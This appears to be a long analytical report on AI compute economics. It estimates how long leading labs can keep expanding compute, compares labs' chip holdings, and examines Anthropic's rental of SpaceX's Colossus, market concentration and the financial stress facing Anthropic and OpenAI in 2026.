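| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% | Years to reach 100% |
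|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 3.4 times | 2.5 times | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

Lowering only the world's growth brings the limit forward by more than two years, from mid-2031 to mid-2029. Lowering the labs' growth as well undoes most of that change. The starting share matters less. Starting the labs at 15 percent instead of 20 would delay the limit in the second row by only about seven months.

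The calculation leaves out several things, most of which would bring the limit closer. Google, Meta and SpaceX also want more compute. If the five largest labs together used 40 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, and each increased its use fourfold a year, they would be using all of it in about two years. Much of the world's compute is also unavailable to labs because it runs advertising systems or belongs to companies in China. If only 60 percent were available to Anthropic and OpenAI, the time to reach the limit in the second row would be 2.3 years.

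The number of AI chips in use is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts all chips delivered, including some not yet installed and others since retired. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running. The count also omits chips from smaller designers, which lowers the total.

The most important omission is probably price. As the labs bid for a larger share of compute, rents rise, so each dollar buys less and manufacturers have more reason to expand. The labs would then approach the limit gradually, and some of the slowdown would come long before they reached it.

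### What it would take to keep growing fourfold

If two labs held 80 percent of the world's compute and the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, the labs could increase their combined compute 3.1-fold for one more year by taking all the rest. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's total, at 2.5-fold a year.

For AI companies to keep increasing their compute fourfold a year, the world's production of compute would need to grow fourfold too. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, capital expenditure has to triple every year (4 ÷ 1.3 is about 3.1). In 2025, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose 70 percent and newly installed compute rose 2.7-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before, perhaps because companies moved more of their budgets to AI chips. If compute per dollar kept improving at that rate, spending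 would need to grow 2.5-fold a year.

Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to between $6 trillion and $10 trillion in 2029, about 5 to 10 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Actual spending is rising much more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 11 percent from the previous quarter. At that rate, it would grow about 1.5-fold a year.

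Electricity may become a problem even without fourfold growth. Leading chips do about 40 percent more computing per watt each year, so if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it needs about 1.8 times as much power each year, or 18 times as much after five years. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to only triple between 2025 and 2030. At the same efficiency gains, that would let compute grow about 1.75-fold a year. Either the IEA's projection is too low, efficiency will improve much faster, or the growth of world compute will slow well before 2030.

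The world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing even if capital expenditure stopped rising. If the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stayed flat, the stock would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, assuming chips kept improving by 30 percent a year and few wore out.

### Is money or hardware the bottleneck?

Some companies that rent out chips say instead that capital is the bottleneck. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, which The Information published as partner content, not newsroom reporting, draws on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Its case rests mainly on how much money is needed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt can cost $50 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The total cost could approach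 $7 trillion.

The executives' remarks suggest that money mainly limits rental companies without a customer like Meta. Charles Fisher of Lambda said lenders worry that chips lose value quickly and that rental companies depend on a few large customers. But CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said capital markets "will always have money" to build for customers with investment-grade credit. Nebius could use Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any capacity that Nebius didn't sell to others. Fisher also blamed timing, since demand appears much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

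Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to become the limit soon because lenders provided nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's build-out, most of it with support from Google or Broadcom. This evidence comes from a single lab with exceptional growth, at a time when investors were eager to lend. The IEA warns that data centres now cost too much for companies to build from their own funds, so the pace of construction depends on market sentiment. The hyperscalers' spending is also close to exceeding the cash their businesses bring in.

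Prices are a better test of which shortage matters most. If the industry as a whole lacked money, chips would go unsold and rents would fall. Instead, rents rose in 2026, memory makers had sold almost everything they could produce, and TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Hardware was therefore the tighter limit that year, at least for buyers with good credit.

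Money and hardware are harder to separate over several years, because today's shortage is partly the result of chipmakers deciding not to build more factories in 2023 and 2024. The memory makers were losing money then, and TSMC doubted that demand would last. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them. If construction takes as long as usual, factories that customers pay for in 2026 would start producing between 2028 and 2030.

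## Which labs keep pace, and what holds the others back?

Hardware was the main limit on the AI industry in 2026, but not on every lab. Anthropic had enough customers and cash to use more chips, while SpaceX's AI lab already had more than its customers needed.

### Compute at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading labs. The table gives median estimates in H100-equivalents. The 2024 figures and the SpaceX row come mostly from the accompanying documentation, and the last column is calculated from the medians.

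| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 percent range, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0 times |
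| SpaceX's AI arm | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 3.1 times |

OpenAI and DeepMind are too close in compute to rank. Anthropic's estimated range overlaps OpenAI's, but Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute, partly because OpenAI raised about 50 percent more money in 2025.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that the company disclosed. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, and converts the power to H100-equivalents for each type of chip. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the main estimate.

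Anthropic has published no such figure, so the estimate relies on the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to its investors. About half of that capacity probably ran on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per megawatt than the rest. At an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 1,377 megawatts come to 1.19 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity in that memo. But two Amazon campuses alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million is plausible.

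For DeepMind, Epoch AI works down from the parent company's chips:

4.98 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The 46 percent is mostly guesswork. Google says half of its machine learning compute serves its cloud business, but this helps only a little because that half includes companies' use of DeepMind's own Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for about 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half. The calculation for Meta is similar. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps three quarters were running, and its lab used about half of those.

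SpaceX's range is the narrowest because the company has stated how many chips its Colossus data centres contain. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was running by December. Epoch AI's announcement gave a slightly lower median, 615,000.

The labs were closer in R&D compute than these totals suggest. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its compute budget on R&D, which would be about 700,000. OpenAI therefore had nearly 50 percent more compute than Anthropic overall but only about a quarter more for R&D.

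There is no comparable set of estimates for 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. OpenAI itself forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Anthropic's growth is easier to follow because much of it came from a few large sites. The Amazon campus in Indiana added about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, and SpaceX supplied considerably more.

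### Anthropic's wait for capacity

Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. That was almost fifteen times its compute bill for the third quarter. Yet it bought half of that quarter's compute under expensive short-term commitments, so more money would not have quickly brought it much more compute.

Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, blames Anthropic's compute disadvantage on its own caution. Dario Amodei had criticised unnamed rivals for "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. Kim argues that Anthropic underestimated how fast demand for compute would grow, and that this would probably hurt the company.

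The shortage of computing capacity mainly cost Anthropic money and made it dependent on a competitor, but it still overtook OpenAI in revenue. More capacity might have widened its lead, although OpenAI, which ordered more aggressively, had more trouble with investors by the autumn.

### SpaceX rents Colossus to a competitor

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the price from SpaceX's share prospectus. The two companies then expanded the deal several times. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus with those in Anthropic's.

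| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest date to give notice | After the first three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period, for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

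The June terms covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If Colossus 1 supplied 230,000 of them, mostly from an older generation, and Colossus 2 supplied 95,000 newer ones, the total was roughly 520,000 H100-equivalents. That would make the price about $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour, well below the $5.70 obtained by dividing the payment by Colossus 1's capacity alone. Google agreed to pay more than $3.30 an hour in its own SpaceX contract, which started in October. It pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, presumably newer ones, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour.

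SpaceX had several reasons to rent out chips that its own lab might have used. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that mismatched chips and delays in passing data had made it hard to connect Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or an older chip can hold up all the others. These problems matter less for inference because different groups of chips can serve different customers.

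Renting out data centres also paid xAI far better than selling its own models. The June terms were worth more than fifteen times its earlier annualised revenue. Its chatbot, Grok, did not have enough paying users to use all the capacity of the data centres Elon Musk had built for it.

SpaceX has since begun renting out compute on a large scale. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided $5.0 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic's short-term compute for the same quarter also came to $5.0 billion. It seems likely that SpaceX supplied all of it, though the matching figures don't prove this. Once SpaceX is delivering all the agreed compute, Anthropic will owe it $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on compute from all its suppliers in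 the third quarter.

SpaceX's compute rental business competes with its own lab for chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. Musk also told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offence, and sidelined projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video.

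By a rough calculation, SpaceX's lab may have little compute left for itself. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, which would bring the two sites to about 2.1 million. At $3.30 to $4.50 an hour, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would pay for 0.9 to 1.3 million of these. Subtracting Google's share as well would leave SpaceX's lab with perhaps 0.5 to 0.8 million, about what it used at the end of 2025. It could have more if SpaceX builds faster than Epoch AI expected in September. SpaceX also has to supply compute to Cursor, the coding-tool company it acquired in 2026.

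The deal shows that owning chips is not enough to keep a lab at the frontier. In a shortage, the owner can earn more by renting its chips to a lab whose models sell better, but this leaves fewer chips for improving its own models. SpaceX can use the cash from the deal to build more data centres, so it could still return to the race later.

The contract gives Anthropic less security than its size suggests. Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". From early 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice and take back about as much compute as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. Cape Fear Advisors note that most of Anthropic's conditional long-term capacity is due only after September 2027, so replacements may not be ready in time.

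### Google and Meta have other uses for their chips

Google could afford to give DeepMind far more compute. It probably owns more AI chips than any other company, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that an H100-equivalent hour on its own TPUs costs DeepMind less than $1, partly because Google doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. But DeepMind must compete for these chips with outside customers, who would pay several times that cost, and with Google's search and advertising systems.

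Anthropic is one of those customers. DeepMind can't use the TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic, though Google earns rent on them and owns part of Anthropic. Google's deal with SpaceX shows that even the company with the most compute can run short. Google is renting 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX, equal to about 8 percent of the chips it had running at the end of 2025. It may want them for cloud customers who prefer Nvidia chips rather than for DeepMind.

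Meta faces a similar choice. Its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year and depends on recommender systems that run on the same kinds of chip as language models. A small improvement in those systems is immediately worth a lot, while the return on a frontier model is uncertain. In early 2025, Meta expected most of its capital expenditure that year to go to its core business, including recommenders, rather than to generative AI.

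Later that year Meta gave its lab a higher priority, but by then money and chips were probably not its main problem. The lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model of 2025, on 32,000 H100s but never released it. The company then spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI to help lead its research. The deal suggests Meta thought it lacked people and methods more than hardware.

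### Smaller Western labs lack money

Mistral, a French lab, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, one of the largest funding rounds for a European AI company. That was about $2 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's figure for typical construction costs, it would pay for about 50 megawatts of data centre capacity.

Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models, rents compute from SpaceX. It will pay $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). At the prices Google and Anthropic pay, that would be enough to rent 45,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents, about 4 or 5 percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Constantin notes that Nvidia has invested in Reflection and also supplies SpaceX's chips. The contract is a very large bet for a young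 company, but it still leaves Reflection far behind the five labs in the table.

Small labs cannot close this gap with their own sales. In an analysis of 34 leading AI start-ups by The Information, cited in The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*, OpenAI and Anthropic earned 89 percent of the revenue. The other 32 together earned about $9 billion a year, less than Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter. Some of them build applications rather than models, so the smaller labs' share is even lower.

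Lenders can't easily cover the shortfall either. A lab with neither sales like Anthropic's nor guarantors such as Google and Broadcom has to sell shares, and it would soon need to raise more than the whole company is worth.

### Chinese labs are short of both chips and revenue

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits several times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek belonged to a profitable hedge fund, so it could have paid for more chips than it was able to buy.

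Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, but its output has been small. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American export official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Each was slower than an H100, so that output would be less than an eighth of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Kessler had an interest in showing that the export controls worked, and Huawei has expanded since.

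More money alone would not quickly raise Huawei's output. Export controls bar TSMC from making its AI chips, and they prevent SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that does make them, from buying the most advanced lithography machines. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies have got around some of these limits by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which requires money and leaves them exposed to new American rules.

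Most Chinese labs have much less money than their American rivals. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Based on the two American labs' August run rate, that would be about $10 billion a year, or an average of less than $2 billion per firm, though the exact amount depends on which months Epoch AI compared.

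Shortages of chips and money make each other worse. A lab with few chips can't serve many customers, which limits its revenue, and low revenue gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Lifting the export controls would immediately help well-funded companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but a smaller lab such as Z.ai would still have to find the money for chips.

### How large orders crowd out smaller buyers

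When a shortage raises the price of compute, buyers who have fixed budgets or earn less from each hour make most of the cuts. Suppose a small lab can spend $100 million on compute. If the price of an H100-hour rises from $2 to $2.60, the lab gets 38 million hours instead of 50 million. A richer lab that earns $8.70 from each hour still makes a large profit at the new price, so it has little reason to buy less.

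The higher price weakens the small lab's models only slightly. On Ho and colleagues' scale, training a model with 23 percent less compute lowers its capability by about 0.04, roughly what the frontier gains in a month. Running fewer experiments would add to the delay. The higher price affects sales more directly, because a lab with 23 percent fewer inference chips can serve 23 percent fewer requests.

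When chips are scarce, priority with suppliers may matter more than price. A small lab might be willing to pay the same price per chip as a large one and still have to wait, because suppliers usually first serve the customers that order the most and seem most likely to return. Large labs also help design future chips and sometimes sell shares to their suppliers, which gives those suppliers another reason to favour them.

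Long contracts keep computing capacity off the market for years. They also determine what gets built, because a developer can use a ten-year lease signed by Anthropic to borrow for a new data centre. A start-up that may not exist in three years can't offer a lease that lenders would trust, so it has to rent leftover capacity, usually for shorter periods and at higher prices.

Small labs often rent from specialist cloud companies, which also have to borrow. Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. He competes with them to sell compute, so his warning calls for some caution. But the day after his post, banks and investors committed $63 billion to chips for Anthropic. If he is even partly right, credit is going to the largest labs' suppliers while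 other suppliers struggle to get it.

Some of this pressure should ease with time. Large orders pay for new factories and chip designs, and chips that Anthropic no longer needs will go back on the market. Reflection rents from a company that expanded far beyond its own lab's needs. Meanwhile, the leaders can use their extra compute to develop another generation or two of models.

### Will the frontier become more concentrated?

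In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton gave a general reason why some industries stay concentrated even as they grow. He distinguished costs that technology fixes, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, from costs that firms choose, such as advertising and research. He called the chosen costs endogenous sunk costs, "sunk" because a firm can't get the money back if it leaves the market.

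In a simple version of his theory, customers spend a total of S and N identical firms compete for it. Each firm earns S/N² before paying its entry cost F. New firms enter until nothing is left over, so

N = √(S ÷ F)

If F is fixed and the market grows a hundredfold, the number of firms grows tenfold.

Now suppose that firms can spend more on development to make a better product, and that raising quality by 1 percent costs β percent more. Here quality means how much customers are willing to pay. A larger market makes better quality more profitable, so each firm spends more, and the cost of competing rises as fast as the market. The number of firms that can cover their costs then follows from

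N + 1/N = 2 + β/2

S has dropped out of the formula, so the market has room for the same number of firms however large it becomes. The table gives that number for three guesses at how much quality improves when a firm spends 1 percent more on development.

| Gain in quality from 1 percent more spending | β | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 percent | 5 | 4.3 |
| 0.4 percent | 2.5 | 2.9 |

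Frontier AI resembles the second case. Revenue has grown enormously, but labs have responded with larger R&D budgets, and few new companies have been able to match them. The numbers in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured β for AI and the model assumes that every customer wants the same thing. In later work, Sutton showed that an industry can stay less concentrated if separate lines of research serve separate groups of customers. Companies that specialise in speech or video may survive for this reason, even if they can't compete in general-purpose models.

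Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra apply similar reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They describe fierce competition among the leading developers, but expect economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration. A lab pays once to develop a model it can sell to many customers, and one general model can serve many industries. They also worry that companies that control chips, cloud computing or popular software could use that control to favour their own models.

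The feedback between revenue and compute could add to this, but it doesn't always favour the leader. If two labs follow the small model described earlier and differ only in size, the ratio of their revenues each year is the previous year's ratio raised to the power e, the elasticity of revenue. If e is 0.4, a tenfold lead shrinks to 2.5-fold after one year and 1.4-fold after two. If e is 1.2, it grows to 16-fold and then 27-fold.

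The loop therefore widens a lead by itself only if the elasticity e is above 1 for an individual lab. That could happen for a while when customers are moving quickly to the best model. If e is lower, leaders can still extend their lead if they get cheaper capital, earlier deliveries or better methods than their followers.

The five labs' combined compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled, so their share of it grew. But compute did not become more concentrated among the five. The largest lab had 29 percent of their total at the end of 2024 and 28 percent a year later. Revenue is more concentrated, although The Decoder's 89 percent figure excludes Google and Meta because they are not start-ups.

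The leading group has also been stable. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* recalls that by mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were the five "finalists" because they had good models and enough capital to keep scaling. Epoch AI tracked the same five two years later. In 2025, Sequoia thought that compute was becoming abundant and that talent would matter more, which would help new labs such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. The 2026 shortage contradicted the forecast about compute, but Meta's difficulties support the one about talent.

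### Why followers can stay months behind

The strongest evidence against concentration is how quickly cheaper models catch up. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, matched what the best closed models had achieved six to seven months earlier.

Fast progress makes such a short delay possible even for a lab with much less compute. If the follower uses methods as good as the leader's, and both labs' effective compute grows by the same factor each year, then

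delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Ho and colleagues' central figures imply that effective compute grows about 27-fold a year (4.5-fold from larger training runs multiplied by 6-fold from better methods). At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 8 months behind, and one with a hundredth about 17 months. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the lab with a tenth would be 17 months behind. A slowdown in AI progress could therefore increase the number of months by which the leaders are ahead.

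Z.ai seems to lag less than this formula predicts. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, roughly 37 times what Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025, which implies a delay of about 13 months. The actual delay in cybersecurity was half that. Z.ai may have learned from the leaders which experiments to skip, or trained on the outputs of their models. Its budget may also have grown faster than OpenAI's. The delay could be longer for other skills.

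Followers can't copy everything, though. The formula assumes that good methods spread immediately, but leading labs now publish few details of how they train their models. A follower also needs inference chips to serve its customers, and learning from the leader does little to reduce what it spends on them.

Customers can switch easily, which also makes it harder for any lab to keep a permanent lead. Many applications already send requests to several companies' models, as Fradkin found, so a lab that falls behind can lose sales within weeks. Anthropic gained from this when it overtook OpenAI, and could lose its lead the same way. Long contracts and software built around one company's agents may make switching harder in future.

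So far, these pressures have changed the order of the leaders more than they have spread revenue. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed more than three times as many tokens as American ones by June 2026, yet China's leading firms earn only a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so it isn't typical of the market. But the contrast suggests that customers use older or cheaper capabilities heavily and pay most for the newest ones. If so, a lab can earn most of the industry's revenue with a six-month lead and lose it by falling six months behind.

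## What happens when revenue falls short or a lab wants to slow down?

Anthropic buys most of its compute under contracts that run for years, but many of its customers can leave at short notice. In the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of its revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Even if all of that fell due within a year, it would cover about 15 percent of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay between October 2026 and September 2027, almost all of it for compute.

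Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Most customers are also unlikely to leave all at once, because they have built software and working habits around Claude. But a business that pays by use can cut back without cancelling.

### A stress test for Anthropic

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year. If sales stayed at that level, the $69.8 billion of commitments would exceed revenue by almost $2 billion. Anthropic's other costs, excluding a non-cash charge of roughly $2 billion for donations, were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year.

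Anthropic spent 57 percent of its revenue on compute in the first nine months of 2026. To keep compute at that share, it needs about $122 billion of revenue over the year. Revenue would have to grow 25 percent every quarter, about half the growth rate in the third quarter. The table shows this case and three worse ones, assuming that other costs stay at $23 billion and that suppliers deliver on time.

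| Sales, October 2026 – September 2027 | Revenue | Commitments as a share of revenue | Left after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by half at once | $34 billion | 205% | −$59 billion |
| Stay flat | $68 billion | 103% | −$25 billion |
| Grow 10% a quarter | $87 billion | 80% | −$6 billion |
| Grow 25% a quarter | $122 billion | 57% | +$30 billion |

Anthropic would break even with growth of about 13 percent a quarter. The last two rows are somewhat optimistic because commissions to cloud providers and some other costs rise with sales.

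Anthropic could survive any of these years. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its listing and the accompanying share sale to suppliers brought in another $117.6 billion. Even the worst case in the table would use less than a quarter of the combined $264 billion.

The following years are harder, because commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would have only about $8 billion left at the end of 2030. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out around September 2029.

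Both dates are probably too late. Part of the $264 billion is credit, which Anthropic would have to repay, and lenders can attach conditions and end dates, as Amazon did with its facility. The calculation also leaves out the $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

However, Anthropic would not have to keep every contract. About a quarter of its commitments after the first year are conditional. If the same share applied to the period up to 2030 and all of those contracts lapsed, Anthropic would save about $95 billion but lose the compute. In the first year, only $4.3 billion is conditional. Anthropic could cut spending more quickly by cancelling its SpaceX agreements, which it can do with 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, they cost about $3.1 billion a month.

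### OpenAI's shortfall in late 2026

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. That was about 20 percent below its internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The target must therefore have been around $62 billion, about 25 percent above September's level. That target was reasonable, given that revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Landymore reports that, according to insiders, customers had not increased their spending.

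OpenAI meanwhile expected to use much more cash than it had planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports an expected $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027. In February, OpenAI had forecast $25 billion for 2026, according to 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026). It used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the new forecast implies an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three.

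Higher spending caused this overrun, not weak sales. OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion for 2026, about 16 percent more than it had forecast earlier. 杨 attributes most of the extra spending to compute contracts and hardware development, which includes a custom AI chip and a consumer device. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion on revenue of about $10 billion.

OpenAI's plan for 2027 depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion. To meet it, annualised revenue would have to grow at a steady rate from $50 billion to about $190 billion by the end of the year. If annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $55 billion less than planned. Its payments to Microsoft might fall by up to $11 billion, but it would still owe most of its compute bills, so its cash use could rise from $40 billion to around $84 billion.

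A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At $84 billion a year, that would last about a year and a half. According to 杨, OpenAI's compute agreements were expected to cost about $750 billion through 2030. If $50 billion of that falls in 2026, the rest averages $175 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, or 3.5 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Anthropic's yearly commitments between late 2027 and 2030 average 1.7 times its annualised revenue.

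OpenAI was already having trouble raising money before the November figures leaked. It had cut its funding round to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation and then given investors more time, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The full $20 billion would cover only half the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved.

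News of the stalled revenue came out on December 4. *“钱”途未卜* (卓 and 陈, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent that day and the Nasdaq index fell 2.4 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12 percent. Nvidia's chief executive had faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before, and investors were also worried about rising interest rates, so the news about OpenAI can't have caused all of these falls. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, but they should have fallen too if investors had taken the news as a sign that demand for AI in general was weakening.

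The episode is evidence that more compute does not reliably bring more revenue. OpenAI was spending heavily on compute and had just released a new model, yet sales stopped growing. Sarah Friar's argument that compute limits OpenAI's sales may have been right for 2023 to 2025, but it fits these two months badly. If customers had been waiting for capacity, OpenAI should have been able to turn new chips into revenue even if its latest model was disappointing.

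But two months is too short a period to show that growth has ended. OpenAI's revenue still grew by about half in the five months from mid-year, equivalent to 2.6-fold growth a year. Its enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter, and its next model may sell better. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also struggled in the third quarter, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI may have taken some revenue from Anthropic that summer and lost some of it back in the autumn.

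The measure is also uncertain because it includes a projection of usage, and OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. A small change in usage over a few weeks could move an annualised figure by billions of dollars.

### How a shortfall would spread

A lab that misses its sales target would probably first stop buying short-term compute and sign fewer new contracts. Even these cuts could hurt chipmakers badly, because chip sales depend on how much compute labs add rather than how much they use.

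Suppose a lab tripled its chips from 33 to 100 in the past year by buying 67, and planned to triple them again by buying 200 more. If it buys only 50, its compute still grows by 50 percent, but its supplier sells a quarter fewer chips than last year and three quarters fewer than it expected. Economists call this the accelerator effect. It is one reason a flat quarter at OpenAI could move Nvidia's share price so much.

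The effects would reach cloud companies next. Large ones could absorb the loss of a lab's payments for some time. OpenAI accounted for only about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft could offer the freed servers to other customers. A specialist cloud company that has borrowed to build for one or two labs would be much less able to absorb the loss, because it would still owe its lenders if a lab stopped paying.

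Guarantors would then have to pay. If Anthropic defaulted, Google could owe rent on five data centres while its shares in Anthropic lost value and Anthropic stopped buying Google's cloud services. Broadcom could owe lenders for chips that had become hard to sell, and might not be repaid for any Anthropic notes it had accepted in place of rent. A single default would cause all of these losses, so a supplier that looks well diversified could be much more exposed than it seems. Circular financing makes this worse because the supplier's investment and its sales depend on the same customer.

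Hyperscalers also have less spare cash than they used to. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in before it invests. A company that spends more than this has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building, even before it pays dividends. Some of the five have more room to spend than others.

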